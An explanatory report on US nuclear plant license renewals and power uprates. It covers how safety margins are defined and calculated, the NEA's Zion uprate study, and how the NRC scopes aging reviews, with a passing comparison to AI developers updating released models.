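# Nuclear Plant License Renewal and Power Uprates: Showing Again That Safety Margins Hold

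## Reactor licenses, licensed power and the rules for changing them

The operating license of a US nuclear power plant sets, among other things, how long the plant may run and how much heat its reactor may produce. The first license lasts up to 40 years. Nearly all US reactors have since received a license renewal extending that to 60 years, and more than a quarter now have permission to run for 80. Many have also received a power uprate, which is an approved increase in maximum heat output. For a renewal or an uprate, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, requires the owner to show that the plant's safety margins still hold under the new conditions. A safety margin is the difference between a calculated value, such as the peak temperature of the fuel in an accident, and its limit. This report calls showing this again "re-certification",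 though the NRC uses the terms "renewal" and "amendment". The practice is of some interest to developers of AI models, who also change their products after release and have to decide how much of the earlier safety work still applies.

### How a reactor makes electricity

Reactor fuel is uranium dioxide, a ceramic, in small pellets stacked inside long sealed metal tubes. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fragments come to rest inside the pellet and heat it, while the neutrons released go on to split more nuclei. Water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away. It also slows the neutrons, and in these reactors the chain reaction cannot continue unless they are slowed. The heat makes steam, which turns a turbine and generator, and a condenser turns the spent steam back into water for reuse.

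Only about a third of a reactor's heat becomes electricity, so engineers quote two figures for every plant, megawatts thermal for the heat and megawatts electric for the power that reaches the grid. A reactor of 3,000 megawatts thermal delivers roughly 1,000 megawatts electric. The license limits the thermal figure because the fuel and cooling systems have to handle the heat. An owner who installs a more efficient turbine can sell more electricity from the same heat without changing the licensed thermal power.

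US nuclear plants use two types of reactor. In a pressurized-water reactor, pumps push water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, and this pressure keeps the water liquid at around 300 °C. The water then passes through thousands of thin tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water outside the tubes. In a boiling-water reactor, the water is at about half that pressure and boils in the reactor vessel. The steam passes through a dryer at the top of the vessel and goes directly to the turbine. Higher power produces more steam, and in a boiling-water reactor the extra steam rushes through equipment inside the vessel.

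### Barriers, decay heat and the loss of coolant

Three barriers keep the radioactive products of fission away from the public. The first is the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel pellets. The second is the coolant boundary, which consists of the steel reactor vessel and the pipes, pumps and valves that hold the high-pressure water. The third is the containment, a surrounding structure of steel or steel-lined concrete that is strong enough to hold the steam a broken pipe would release. License renewal depends on whether these barriers will still work when they are decades older, and an uprate depends on whether they can withstand the demands of higher power.

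Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products in the fuel keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat is 6 or 7 percent of full power at shutdown and about half a percent a day later. In a reactor rated at 3,000 megawatts thermal, that is about 200 megawatts at first and about 15 the next day, more than enough to melt the core if the heat isn't removed. It also rises with the power at which the reactor has been running, so a plant that raises its power by 20 percent must remove about 20 percent more decay heat, with the same emergency pumps unless the owner replaces them.

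That is why the loss-of-coolant accident is so important in reactor licensing. It begins with a break in the coolant boundary, at worst the sudden severing of the largest pipe. The hot water flashes to steam and rushes into the containment. The chain reaction dies away as the water is lost, but decay heat continues, and the uncovered cladding heats up fast. Emergency systems must refill the vessel before the cladding gets hot enough to react with the steam, which would make the metal brittle, release more heat and produce hydrogen. The NRC requires each owner to show by calculation that the plant would withstand such a break, which makes it a design-basis accident. Licensed thermal power is an input to that calculation, so to raise it the owner must repeat the calculation or show that the old result still covers the new power.

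A milder version happened at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open, operators cut back the emergency water and part of the core was uncovered. The National's *Google backs 'existing nuclear plants' as AI strains US energy grid* (2026) reports that a partial evacuation followed and that the clean-up is still going on.

### What the license fixes, and how an owner changes it

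An operating license states the owner, the reactor, the expiry date and the maximum thermal power. Its attached technical specifications set operating limits, list the safety equipment that must be in working order and prescribe the tests that prove it. The license is part of a wider set of requirements and commitments particular to each plant, called the current licensing basis. Changing the license or its technical specifications requires a license amendment. The owner applies with supporting analysis, NRC staff review the application and write a safety evaluation, and people whom the change could harm may ask for a hearing.

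Even a small change to a reactor's power limit requires formal approval. Fort Calhoun, a small plant in Nebraska, needed one license amendment to raise its limit by 1.6 percent and another to lower it again. According to a note under the NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates*, the staff approved an increase from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts thermal in January 2004, based on the use of a more precise flow meter. The supplier then told the owner that the meter might not be accurate enough. On 7 May, before using any of the extra power, the owner asked to return to the old limit, and the NRC approved the change a week later.

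For a renewal, the NRC instead issues a new license in place of the old one. On 2 April 2026 it issued "Renewed Facility Operating License Nos. DPR-80 and DPR-82" for the Diablo Canyon plant in California, according to its notice *Pacific Gas and Electric Company; Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant*. An owner may apply up to 20 years before the current license expires. If the application arrives at least five years before that date, the plant may keep running past it until the NRC decides, as the agency explains in its background paper *Reactor License Renewal*. Diablo Canyon's owner applied in November 2023, too late to meet the five-year condition, but it had already obtained an exemption. Unit 1's original term ended in November 2024, and the reactor ran for some 17 months beyond it during the review.

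### Why the first term was 40 years

The Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to license a commercial reactor for up to 40 years at a time. Congress chose this limit because of "economic and antitrust considerations, not limitations of nuclear technology", according to the NRC's paper. The usual explanation is that utilities paid off a large power station over about 40 years, and that a fixed term prevented any company from holding a license forever. Nobody in the 1950s had estimated, or could have estimated, how long a reactor would last.

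Designers had to assume some operating life when they calculated how often a pipe would heat up and cool down, or how much radiation a vessel wall would absorb, and the 40-year license term was the natural choice. The NRC also says in *Subsequent License Renewal*, its background paper on extending licenses from 60 to 80 years, that some structures and components may have been engineered for a 40-year service life. The license term came before these engineering assumptions, so the common claim that reactors have a 40-year design life gets the history wrong. But a plant's files can still contain calculations that cover only 40 years, and each of those needs attention.

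The NRC began a research program on aging in 1982 and concluded that most of the problems were manageable. A renewal rule followed in 1991. When the agency tried the rule on pilot plants, it found that ordinary maintenance already dealt with many aging effects and that the rule gave too little credit for this, so in 1995 it revised the rule to concentrate on managing the effects of aging. The main dates since the first uprate are these:

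| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1977 | The NRC approves an uprate of 5.5 percent at Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland, the first in its list |
| 1991 | The NRC publishes the license renewal rule, Part 54 of its regulations |
| 1995 | The NRC revises the rule |
| March 2000 | Calvert Cliffs 1 and 2 receive the first renewed licenses, to 60 years |
| December 2019 | Turkey Point 3 and 4 in Florida receive the first subsequent renewals, to 80 years |
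| February 2022 | The Commission finds fault with the environmental reviews behind subsequent renewals |
| August 2024 | NRC staff issue a new generic environmental statement, and subsequent renewals resume |

A footnote to the NRC's uprate list includes power increases before 1977 at plants with provisional licenses, among them 24 percent at Haddam Neck in 1969 and 14 percent at Oyster Creek in 1971. Raising the power of a finished reactor therefore predates the NRC, which opened in 1975.

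Each renewal goes through a safety review and a separate environmental review. The interruption after 2022 came from the environmental review and had nothing to do with the condition of the plants. The Commission ruled that the general environmental statement the staff had relied on did not consider operation from 60 to 80 years. The NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications* lists no approvals between May 2021 and August 2024.

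In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules that would lengthen the 20-year renewal term. The new term would be 40 years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. The NRC appears not to have issued a final version by late November.

### One reactor's history, and the national count

Hatch 1, a boiling-water reactor in Georgia, began commercial operation in December 1975 under a 40-year license. The NRC raised its licensed power by 5 percent in 1995, 8 percent in 1998 and 1.5 percent in 2003, a total of 368 megawatts of heat, or about 15 percent of the original figure. In 2002 the agency renewed the license, extending it to 60 years. In June 2026 it renewed the license again, to August 2054, after a review of less than 12 months, the target under a 2025 presidential order. World Nuclear News' *Georgia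 nuclear power plant cleared for 80-year operating life* (2026) also reports that the owner plans another uprate at the site. The analyses for the years up to 2054 therefore cover a reactor that is older and more powerful than it was when it started up.

Hatch's two units brought the number of commercial reactors with 80-year licenses to 25, at 13 plants, out of 94 in the country, according to the Department of Energy's *THE 80 CLUB* (2026). The number was still 25 in late November. The first nine approvals took five years, and the other 16 came in the 18 months to June, according to Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026).

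Initial renewals are close to complete. The NRC (2026) announced in April that Diablo Canyon's two licenses were the 99th and 100th to be renewed. That total exceeds the number of operating reactors because it includes plants that have since closed. Kewaunee in Wisconsin, for example, obtained its renewal in February 2011 and shut permanently in May 2013, according to the NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives*. A renewed license permits operation, but the owner still decides whether running the plant makes financial sense.

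The NRC lists 172 power uprates approved since 1977, totaling 24,089 megawatts thermal and 8,030 megawatts electric. The electric figure is the thermal figure divided by three, so it looks like a rule-of-thumb conversion rather than a sum of measured outputs. Of these uprates, 73 were small increases from better measurement, 65 were "stretch" uprates of up to about 7 percent, and 34 were extended uprates of up to about 20 percent. The latest entry is from November 2021. The NRC's *Powering Up*, an abstract for a 2026 conference session, still gives 172, which implies that the NRC approved no uprates for more than four years.

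### Why owners want more power again

The pause is ending because electricity demand is growing, above all from data centers for AI. According to Plumer and Elliott's *A new trend in nuclear energy*, an uprate upgrades components such as controls, turbines or pumps so that an old plant generates more electricity, and it is faster and cheaper than building a new plant.

The federal government is now also pushing for uprates. A presidential order called for at least 5 gigawatts of them by 2030, and in March 2026 the Energy Department started the UPRISE program to add 2.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2027 and 5 gigawatts by 2029. The trade magazine POWER reported at the launch that the NRC expected about 30 uprate applications through 2030, 16 of them not due until 2027. Together they would add roughly 2.5 gigawatts electric, half of what the presidential order asks for, if the agency approves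 them all and the owners carry them out. The UPRISE targets also count restarts of closed reactors, and the three already under way (Palisades, Three Mile Island 1 and Duane Arnold) would add about 2.2 gigawatts. The 2029 target therefore looks reachable only if almost everything goes to plan, though owners have announced further projects since.

The largest of those came on 6 October 2026, when Google agreed to buy 890 megawatts for 20 years from uprates at 11 reactors run by Constellation, the biggest US nuclear operator. The first power is due in 2028. Business Standard's *Google signs massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy in US* connects the agreement to conditions on the PJM grid, which covers 13 states. Capacity prices there have risen more than elevenfold since 2024, and the grid's managers have proposed that data centers either supply their own power or accept being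 cut off at peak times. Constellation plans to invest more than $4.3 billion. If all of that goes into the uprates, they will cost about $4,800 per kilowatt, perhaps a third of the cost per kilowatt of building Vogtle 3 and 4, the two newest US reactors.

Amazon has a similar 20-year contract for 190 additional megawatts at Calvert Cliffs, according to Investing News Network's *US Nuclear Plants Get Boost from Google, Oracle* (2026). Calvert Cliffs had the first uprate on the NRC's list and received the first renewed license. The Energy Department has conditionally committed to lend the operator Vistra up to $4.2 billion for uprates and modernization at three plants. The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B* puts the uprates at 433 megawatts. The American Nuclear Society's *Constellation Q3 updates* reports another conditional loan commitment, of up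 to $5 billion, for uprates at eight Constellation plants. Critics object that such loans leave citizens paying for the reactors, and some safety groups oppose the restarts.

A survey published in September 2025 by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, found that owners expected more than 95 percent of the 95 units covered to run for at least 80 years, and that 73 percent of sites were planning uprates or had some interest in them. About 48 percent of sites were pursuing at least one change that would allow higher output or longer fuel cycles, according to POWER. One option was a new loss-of-coolant analysis, meant to free safety margin that the owner can use to raise power.

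## What a safety margin is and how it is measured

A new loss-of-coolant analysis can increase a reactor's reported safety margin without any work on the reactor, because the reported margin depends partly on how it is calculated. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives two definitions of margin. In the strict one, from its *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003), the margin is the distance between the value at which a component fails and the actual value in the plant. Engineers seldom know either value precisely, so in practice they use the distance between the calculated value and the acceptance limit, which is the limit that a rule or license sets for the calculated value. Any further distance from the acceptance limit to actual failure is physical margin.

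### The temperature of the cladding

The fuel cladding shows how these values relate. In normal operation it is at about 650 °F (345 °C). Suppose an owner calculates that the hottest spot on the cladding would reach 2,000 °F in the worst loss-of-coolant accident. The acceptance limit, set by the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.46, is 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), so the safety margin is 200 °F. Suppose also that this cladding would actually break up at 2,600 °F. The physical margin is then another 400 °F. The 1,350 °F difference between normal operation and the accident is how much the accident heats the cladding, and doesn't count as margin.

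Cladding has no single failure temperature. The zirconium alloy melts at around 3,350 °F, but metal that has absorbed enough oxygen from the steam can shatter when emergency water suddenly cools it, even if it stayed well below that temperature. Whether it shatters depends on how hot it became, for how long, and what condition it was in beforehand. The limit is therefore set below the temperatures at which engineers expect cladding to fail. Its purpose is to keep the core in a shape that water can cool, and the IAEA notes that a calculated margin of zero does not mean the core has lost that shape.

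*Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, a regulation published online in the government's eCFR, sets four more criteria for the same accident. Oxidation may consume no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen produced may not exceed 1 percent of what the cladding around the fuel could generate if all of it reacted. The core must keep a coolable shape, and cooling must continue for as long as the decay heat requires. The owner has to analyze enough breaks of different sizes and in different places to be sure of including the worst.

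A plant therefore has many margins, measured in different units, so they can't be added together. In *The Problem of Safety Margin Assessment within the Risk-Informed Regulation*, a study from Spain's nuclear regulator, Izquierdo Rocha, Hortal Reymundo and colleagues (2017) trace these margins along the chain from the fuel to the radiation dose outside the plant. They conclude that a margin for the plant as a whole makes sense only as a qualitative idea. They also point out that if the dose analysis assumed a larger radioactive release than the accident analysis predicts, it remains valid after a change to the plant as long as the newly predicted release is still below the assumed one. Without such margins, any change would require redoing every calculation further down the chain, and re-certification would cost far more.

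### Conservative and best-estimate calculations

The first loss-of-coolant analyses dealt with uncertainty by using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, called conservatisms. Appendix K of the NRC's regulations still allows this method. Analysts who use it must, for example, set decay heat 20 percent above a standard curve from 1971 and assume that the reactor was running 2 percent above its licensed power when the accident began, unless better instruments justify a smaller figure. The result is a single temperature that is probably too high, but the analysis doesn't show by how much.

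Since 1988 the regulation has also allowed a realistic calculation, as long as the owner estimates the uncertainty and shows "a high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. Under NRC guidance, 95 percent is high enough. Engineers call this a best-estimate calculation with uncertainty and usually hold it to the 95/95 criterion. This requires 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of possible outcomes lie below the reported value. The 95 percent of outcomes accounts for variation in the accident itself, and the 95 percent confidence accounts for the limited number of times the analyst has run the computer model.

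The number of runs comes from a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. For each run, the analyst draws random values for the uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat, the flow from the emergency pumps and the width of the gap between pellet and cladding. Each run has a 95 percent chance of landing in the lower 95 percent of outcomes, so the chance that all *n* runs land there is 0.95 to the power *n*, or 4.8 percent for 59 runs. The analyst can therefore be just over 95 percent confident that the highest of 59 results is at or above the value that bounds 95 percent of outcomes, and reports that result. Making the same claim about temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together requires 124 runs.

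Suppose the owner in the earlier example switches from the conservative calculation, which gave 2,000 °F, to the realistic one, which gives a central value of 1,600 °F and a 95/95 value of 1,850 °F. The reported margin grows from 200 °F to 350 °F, although the pipes, pumps and fuel have not changed. Replacing a conservatism with better measurement or analysis is called margin recapture, and the owner can use the extra 150 °F to raise power. According to the IAEA, better computer models have in several cases allowed higher power without changing the acceptance criteria.

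Even in the realistic method, the analyst makes some pessimistic assumptions, namely that the break happens, that one part of the most needed safety system fails at the same time, and that ordinary plant equipment gives no help. In 2003 many countries combined a realistic computer model with pessimistic inputs, believing that the inputs covered any errors in the model.

A 95/95 value is also only as reliable as the input ranges the analyst chooses. The IAEA's list of error sources includes mismatches between a plant's documents and the plant itself, and differences in how analysts set up the same model. The IAEA rates the quality of the analysts' checking as difficult to quantify. Its experts found in 2001 that a full uncertainty analysis took "extremely large amounts of time and resources". Computers have since removed much of that obstacle, but they haven't made the input ranges more certain.

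The order in which owners use the two methods can also affect how much margin they report. The procedure in the IAEA's paper begins with the conservative calculation and turns to the best-estimate one if the conservative result fails. This is legitimate because a pessimistic calculation can fail a safe plant. But an owner has much less reason to try a second method when the first shows ample margin, so the methods in use will tend to be those that report more margin. The NRC limits later drift by requiring owners to report changes to the model and errors found in it. If their effects on the calculated temperature add up to more than 50 °F, the owner must report within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The sum ignores sign, so an error of 30 °F upward and another of 30 °F downward count as 60 °F.

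### Four ways a reported margin can change

Quite different causes can make a calculated margin larger or smaller. The next table applies them one at a time to the same imaginary plant.

| Change | Calculated value | Limit | Failure | Safety margin | Physical margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 °F | 2,200 °F | 2,600 °F | 200 °F | 400 °F |
| The load rises | 2,080 °F | 2,200 °F | 2,600 °F | 120 °F | 400 °F |
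| The capacity falls | 2,000 °F | 2,200 °F | 2,450 °F | 200 °F | 250 °F |
| The estimate is sharpened | 1,850 °F | 2,200 °F | 2,600 °F | 350 °F | 400 °F |
| The limit is moved | 2,000 °F | 2,300 °F | 2,600 °F | 300 °F | 300 °F |

Fuel gets closer to failure only if the load on it rises or its capacity to withstand that load falls. A more precise estimate changes what people know about the margin, and a new limit changes what they permit.

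Two power increases at Susquehanna, a boiling-water plant in Pennsylvania, show the difference between a higher load and a more precise estimate. According to the NRC, the owner first raised the licensed thermal power by about 4.5 percent, which added heat to every accident the plant must withstand. A later increase of 1.4 percent relied on better instruments, which reduced the uncertainty in the measured power. The instruments alone did not change the accidents, but they made part of the allowance for measurement error unnecessary. The owner then used that part to run the reactor at slightly higher power, which raised the load again.

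A fall in capacity is harder to see, because the point of failure doesn't appear in the reported margin. Cladding picks up hydrogen from the cooling water over years of service. NRC-funded research found that this hydrogen can make the cladding brittle after less oxidation than the 17 percent limit allows. Reported margins didn't change, because the limit stayed the same. NRC's *ECCS Performance Safety Assessment and Audit Report* (2011) reports that staff checked the operating reactors and judged the remaining margin sufficient, based on measured cladding performance, realistic power histories for the fuel and the conservatisms in existing analyses. The reliance on conservatisms is a reason for care with margin recapture, since an owner who has already used one to justify more power can't also use it to cover weaker cladding.

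The temperature limit has changed once. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set an interim limit of 2,300 °F, and the final rule lowered it to 2,200 °F. For a plant with a calculated temperature of 2,150 °F, the reported margin would have fallen from 150 °F to 50 °F without any physical change to the plant.

Later attempts to change the limits have gone slowly. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new criteria to take account of the embrittlement research. Two years later the agency's executive director asked the Commission to approve a final version (McCree, 2016, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria*). In July 2026 the regulation still contained the 2,200 °F and 17 percent limits.

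Outsiders have also challenged the limits. The NRC (2021) denied petitions arguing that 2,200 °F was not conservative enough. In 2022, Ralph Meyer petitioned to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with caps on the share of fuel rods that may rupture, set at 1 percent in a small break and 10 percent in a large one. He cited Germany, where owners must meet such caps. The NRC (2025) denied his petition. The same reactor's margin can be measured in ruptured rods under the German approach or in degrees under the American one, with no simple way to convert between them.

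The NRC's broad revision of its licensing rules, proposed in July 2026, may reopen the question. A letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a statutory panel of outside experts, lists alternative acceptance criteria among the five topics the committee reviewed.

### Margin as a probability

A margin in degrees doesn't tell anyone how likely the fuel is to fail. To answer that, engineers borrow a method from structural reliability and treat both sides as uncertain. The load *L* is the highest temperature the cladding reaches in a given accident, and the capacity *C* is the temperature at which it fails. Each has a probability distribution, and failure occurs when the load equals or exceeds the capacity:

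$$P(L \ge C) = \int_0^\infty f_C(c)\left[\int_c^\infty f_L(l)\,dl\right]dc$$

The inner integral is the chance that the load reaches a particular temperature *c*. The outer integral averages this over all the temperatures at which the cladding might fail. The result measures how much the two distributions overlap.

Suppose the load in the imaginary plant has a mean of 1,600 °F and the capacity a mean of 2,600 °F, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 150 °F. If the accident happens, the chance of failure is about 1.2 in a million. If an uprate adds only 80 °F to the load, that chance rises about sixfold, to 7.2 in a million.

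Good data on capacity are scarce, so studies usually use the acceptance limit instead and calculate the chance that the load exceeds 2,200 °F. In this example, that chance is about 32 in a million before the uprate and 260 in a million after it. Both estimates err on the safe side by overstating the danger. All these figures depend on the far tails of the distributions, where there is the least evidence.

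Analysts must still combine the chance of exceeding the limit in one accident with how often that accident happens. They do this with event trees. Each tree starts from one fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. Each path through the tree is a sequence. Analysts multiply each sequence's yearly frequency by its chance of exceeding the limit, then add the products to get the plant's exceedance frequency. Unlike margins in degrees or percentages, these frequencies can be added across accidents.

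Idaho National Laboratory has developed the same approach under the name risk-informed safety margin characterization. Its RAVEN software explores many versions of an accident, using fast approximations in place of slow simulation codes. Izquierdo Rocha and colleagues say the aim is to assess margins affordably for reactors that run beyond their first license term, and to look for ways to get more out of them. The work is part of an Energy Department program to keep existing reactors in service. Nuclear Engineering International stresses that decision-makers need to consider the costs and schedules of the alternatives as well as the margin.

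### The Zion study

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), the OECD's forum for countries with nuclear programs, ran the fullest public trial of the probabilistic method. Some experts there worried that uprates, longer plant lives and more intensive use of fuel could together erode margins by more than the sum of their separate effects, even "while fulfilling all the regulatory requirements" (NEA, 2007). Experts from 15 countries developed a framework for measuring the combined effect. NEA's *Safety Margin Evaluation* (2011) reports the trial that followed, known as SM2A.

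The NEA had asked the group to study a loss-of-coolant rule that the NRC was then proposing. According to Izquierdo Rocha and colleagues, whose organization took part, the members objected at their first meeting that a new rule does not itself change any plant's margin, and that only the modifications owners then make can do so. This is true of the real distance to failure, but a new limit does change the reported margin. The group chose to study a hypothetical 10 percent uprate instead.

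The group chose Zion, a pressurized-water plant in Illinois, as its test case because the plant had already closed permanently, so the results could not affect anyone's license, and because most teams had computer models of it. The group studied a 10 percent power increase, which was large enough to affect many systems but small enough that the models would not need major changes. It assumed that the extra power came from spreading heat more evenly across the core, while the hottest fuel element stayed at its old power.

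Teams from ten countries divided the event trees among themselves. They looked for the sequences that the uprate might affect most and dropped those expected less than once in ten million years. They then simulated the rest at 100 and 110 percent power and estimated how often the cladding would exceed 2,200 °F:

| Starting event | At 100 percent power | At 110 percent power | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
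| Loss of outside power and feedwater | 2.81 | 3.29 | 0.48 |
| Loss of cooling water to pumps and safety equipment | 1.34 | 1.46 | 0.12 |
| Medium pipe break | 0.84 | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| Large pipe break | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.00003 |
| Broken steam generator tube | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Turbine trip, or loss of main feedwater | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Expected number of times the limit is exceeded per million years of operation.*

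For three other starting events, including a small pipe break, the teams judged the increase to be far below 0.1 and did no uncertainty analysis.

The exceedance frequency almost doubled for the medium break but hardly changed for the large break, which has dominated reactor licensing since the 1970s. The study's design probably accounts for some of this, because the hottest fuel was no hotter at the start of the accident. Another reason is that a sequence that already leads to damage nearly every time can't get much worse, so an uprate adds the most risk in sequences that the plant used to survive narrowly. These sequences may contribute little to the total before the uprate, so an analyst who checks only the largest existing risks will miss them.

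The sequences that contributed most to the increase depended on how long operators took to act or to restore a failed system. Higher power means more decay heat, which leaves less time for either. Data on these delays are scarce, and some teams used distributions with a fixed maximum. The group warned that such distributions can wrongly produce a result of zero because they can exclude the rare long delays in which the fuel overheats.

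The Spanish team's analysis of the loss of cooling water gives an idea of how reliable the numbers are. The team had no access to Zion's operating procedures, so it used those of similar Spanish plants. It had planned to finish with a detailed simulation code but ran out of time and stayed with a simpler one. The sequences it left out had a combined frequency of 0.07 per million years. If the uprate had turned all of them from safe outcomes into damage, the true increase would have been about 60 percent larger than the 0.12 per million years the team reported.

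The group also tested only the temperature limit, a restriction that Izquierdo Rocha and colleagues say would be unacceptable in a real assessment. Because the teams had used different methods, the group declined to add their results into a total for the plant. The comparison between the two power levels is more trustworthy than the results for either level alone, since most errors affect both in the same direction. The group concluded that the method was feasible but left open whether it was worth the effort. For a regulator, the most useful result may be the list of power-sensitive sequences, which doesn't depend on getting every frequency right.

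### Failures outside the model

An exceedance frequency covers only the sequences that analysts thought to include. A missing sequence counts as zero, and more computing does not fix this. The accident at Three Mile Island followed a path that the design analyses had not considered, and after some later uprates, steam dryers cracked under vibrations that the analyses had missed. Even for known hazards, the estimate depends heavily on assumptions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Summary report on the Seismic Safety Margins Research Program*, an earlier study of earthquakes at Zion, found that assumptions could change the estimated frequency of a core melt by a factor of ten. The SM2A scenarios did not include earthquakes.

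Engineers reply that margins were always meant to cover more than the accidents in the analysis. Izquierdo Rocha and colleagues describe them as extra protection that also covers some situations nobody considered. A cooling system sized for a large break under pessimistic assumptions has spare capacity for many smaller problems, whether or not they appear in an event tree.

This is a good answer for any failure that strains the same equipment in the same way. Spare cooling capacity will help with an unforeseen leak, but it does nothing for a steel part that vibrates until it cracks, and operators who misread their instruments may turn the cooling off, as they did at Three Mile Island. The answer is also hard to reconcile with margin recapture. If conservatisms protect against the unforeseen, an owner who replaces them with precise estimates and uses the difference to raise power gives up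 some of that protection, even though every calculated accident still meets its limit.

The IAEA's paper warns that careless use of realistic models can make a reactor less robust. It notes that a regulator may require a minimum margin, which would stop an owner from using up all the extra margin that a better analysis finds. The American temperature rule requires no minimum margin below its 2,200 °F limit, so a calculated 2,199 °F complies.

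## The current licensing basis and what a renewal reopens

An owner who applies to run a reactor for another 20 years doesn't have to recalculate most of its safety margins. The loss-of-coolant analysis, for example, usually stays the same because it doesn't assume any particular length of operation. Part 54 of the NRC's regulations limits the safety review to the effects of aging on certain parts of the plant and to calculations that assumed a fixed operating life. The rest of the current licensing basis carries over into the new term without being reviewed again.

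A plant's current licensing basis consists of every NRC requirement that applies to it, together with the owner's written commitments that are on the public docket and still in effect. The definition in the eCFR's *Requirements for Renewal of Operating Licenses for Nuclear Power Plants* (1995) includes regulations, orders, license conditions, exemptions, technical specifications, the design information in the plant's safety analysis report, and commitments the owner made in letters, such as a reply to an NRC bulletin. The basis changes throughout a plant's life, and no rule requires anyone to collect it in one place. It also differs from plant to plant, according to the site, the design, the date of the license and what has gone wrong there.

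### The argument for a narrow review

Before writing the first renewal rule, the NRC considered three standards for an aging plant: its existing licensing basis, that basis plus new reviews in the areas most important to safety, or the standards for a new plant. It chose the existing basis plus a review of aging, and explained why in the Federal Register (1991).

When the NRC issued a plant's original license, it found that the plant's design, construction and planned operation would adequately protect the public. Since then the NRC has inspected the plant, paid for research, studied mishaps elsewhere, and changed the requirements when it saw a need. The agency therefore considers each plant's licensing basis acceptable today and expects the same oversight to keep it acceptable after year 40.

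If a weakness matters before a plant's 40-year license expires as well as after, the NRC should deal with it now. Leaving it for the renewal review could endanger people in the meantime and would make the repair depend on whether the owner wants a longer license. So the review needs to cover only problems that arise because the plant will run longer, and aging was the only one the NRC could find that applied to plants in general. This part of the argument is hard to fault, because someone who thinks the oversight is poor should want it improved at every plant, including those whose owners never apply for renewal.

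The NRC then divides equipment by how readily its aging shows. A worn pump delivers less water and a failing relay switches late, so routine tests reveal the fault, but a pipe can lose much of its wall and still carry water normally until it bursts. The agency calls parts "active" if they move or change state to do their job, and "passive" if they don't. It leaves active parts to ordinary maintenance and testing. About every 18 months, for instance, operators simulate a loss of coolant together with a loss of outside power. The emergency generators must start and pick up their loads in sequence, valves must close, and the emergency pumps must run, although they usually circulate water in a loop instead of injecting it into the reactor.

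The review also excludes parts that the owner replaces on a fixed schedule, since they don't stay in service long enough for aging to be a concern. It covers only long-lived passive parts and time-limited aging analyses, which are the calculations that assumed a fixed operating life.

### How a component gets in or out

The owner first works out which equipment falls under the rule at all, a step called scoping. Section 54.4 covers three groups:

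- safety-related equipment, which keeps the coolant boundary intact, shuts the reactor down or limits the release of radioactive material in an accident
- other equipment whose failure could stop safety-related equipment from working, such as an unsecured tank that an earthquake could throw onto an emergency pump
- equipment the owner relies on to comply with rules on five specific hazards: fire, accident conditions that damage electrical equipment, sudden cooling of a hot pressurized vessel, failure of the reactor to shut down on demand, and loss of all alternating-current power

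The owner next performs the integrated plant assessment under section 54.21, listing the long-lived passive parts within the scope and explaining how it identified them. For each part, the owner must demonstrate that it will manage the effects of aging well enough for the part to keep doing its job, usually through an inspection program. The owner must also resolve each time-limited aging analysis in one of three permitted ways.

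The reactor vessel goes through every step. It is in scope because it holds the coolant, which it does without moving, and it is not replaced on a schedule. Neutrons from the core also make its steel more brittle over time. The original calculation of that effect typically assumed 40 years of operation, so the owner must also address that calculation.

The motor of an emergency cooling pump is also in scope, but the owner leaves it out of the aging review because it turns. The pump's casing stays in the review because it has to hold pressure and does so without moving. If the motor has to work in the heat and steam of an accident, and the plant's files contain a calculation that its insulation will last 40 years, the owner must still address that calculation.

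| Component | In scope? | Passive? | Long-lived? | Aging review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor vessel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency pump casing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency pump motor | Yes | No | – | No |
| Safety-related power cable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety-related hose replaced every ten years | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weather instruments | Normally no | – | – | No |

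Cables show that the division is about whether aging can be detected. A commenter from outside the agency wanted them excluded because a short circuit shows up immediately. The NRC refused, because heat and radiation make insulation brittle, and the resulting cracks may do no harm until an accident stresses the cable. According to NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal; Revisions* (1995), no method then available could establish how much life a cable had left. Another commenter raised the opposite case of hand-operated valves that emergency procedures rely on but that operators hardly ever turn. Because these valves move, the NRC left them out and relied on owners to maintain or test them. That argument is weaker for these valves than for pumps, because a valve that is rarely turned gives little sign of its condition.

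According to the NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Safety*, agency staff checking an owner's scoping concentrate on what the owner left out. The owner needs to consider only failures that are already part of the licensing basis or that have happened somewhere. The Sierra Club objected that a fault in equipment outside the scope could go unnoticed and start a chain of failures. The NRC replied that its criteria already covered the equipment that mattered most.

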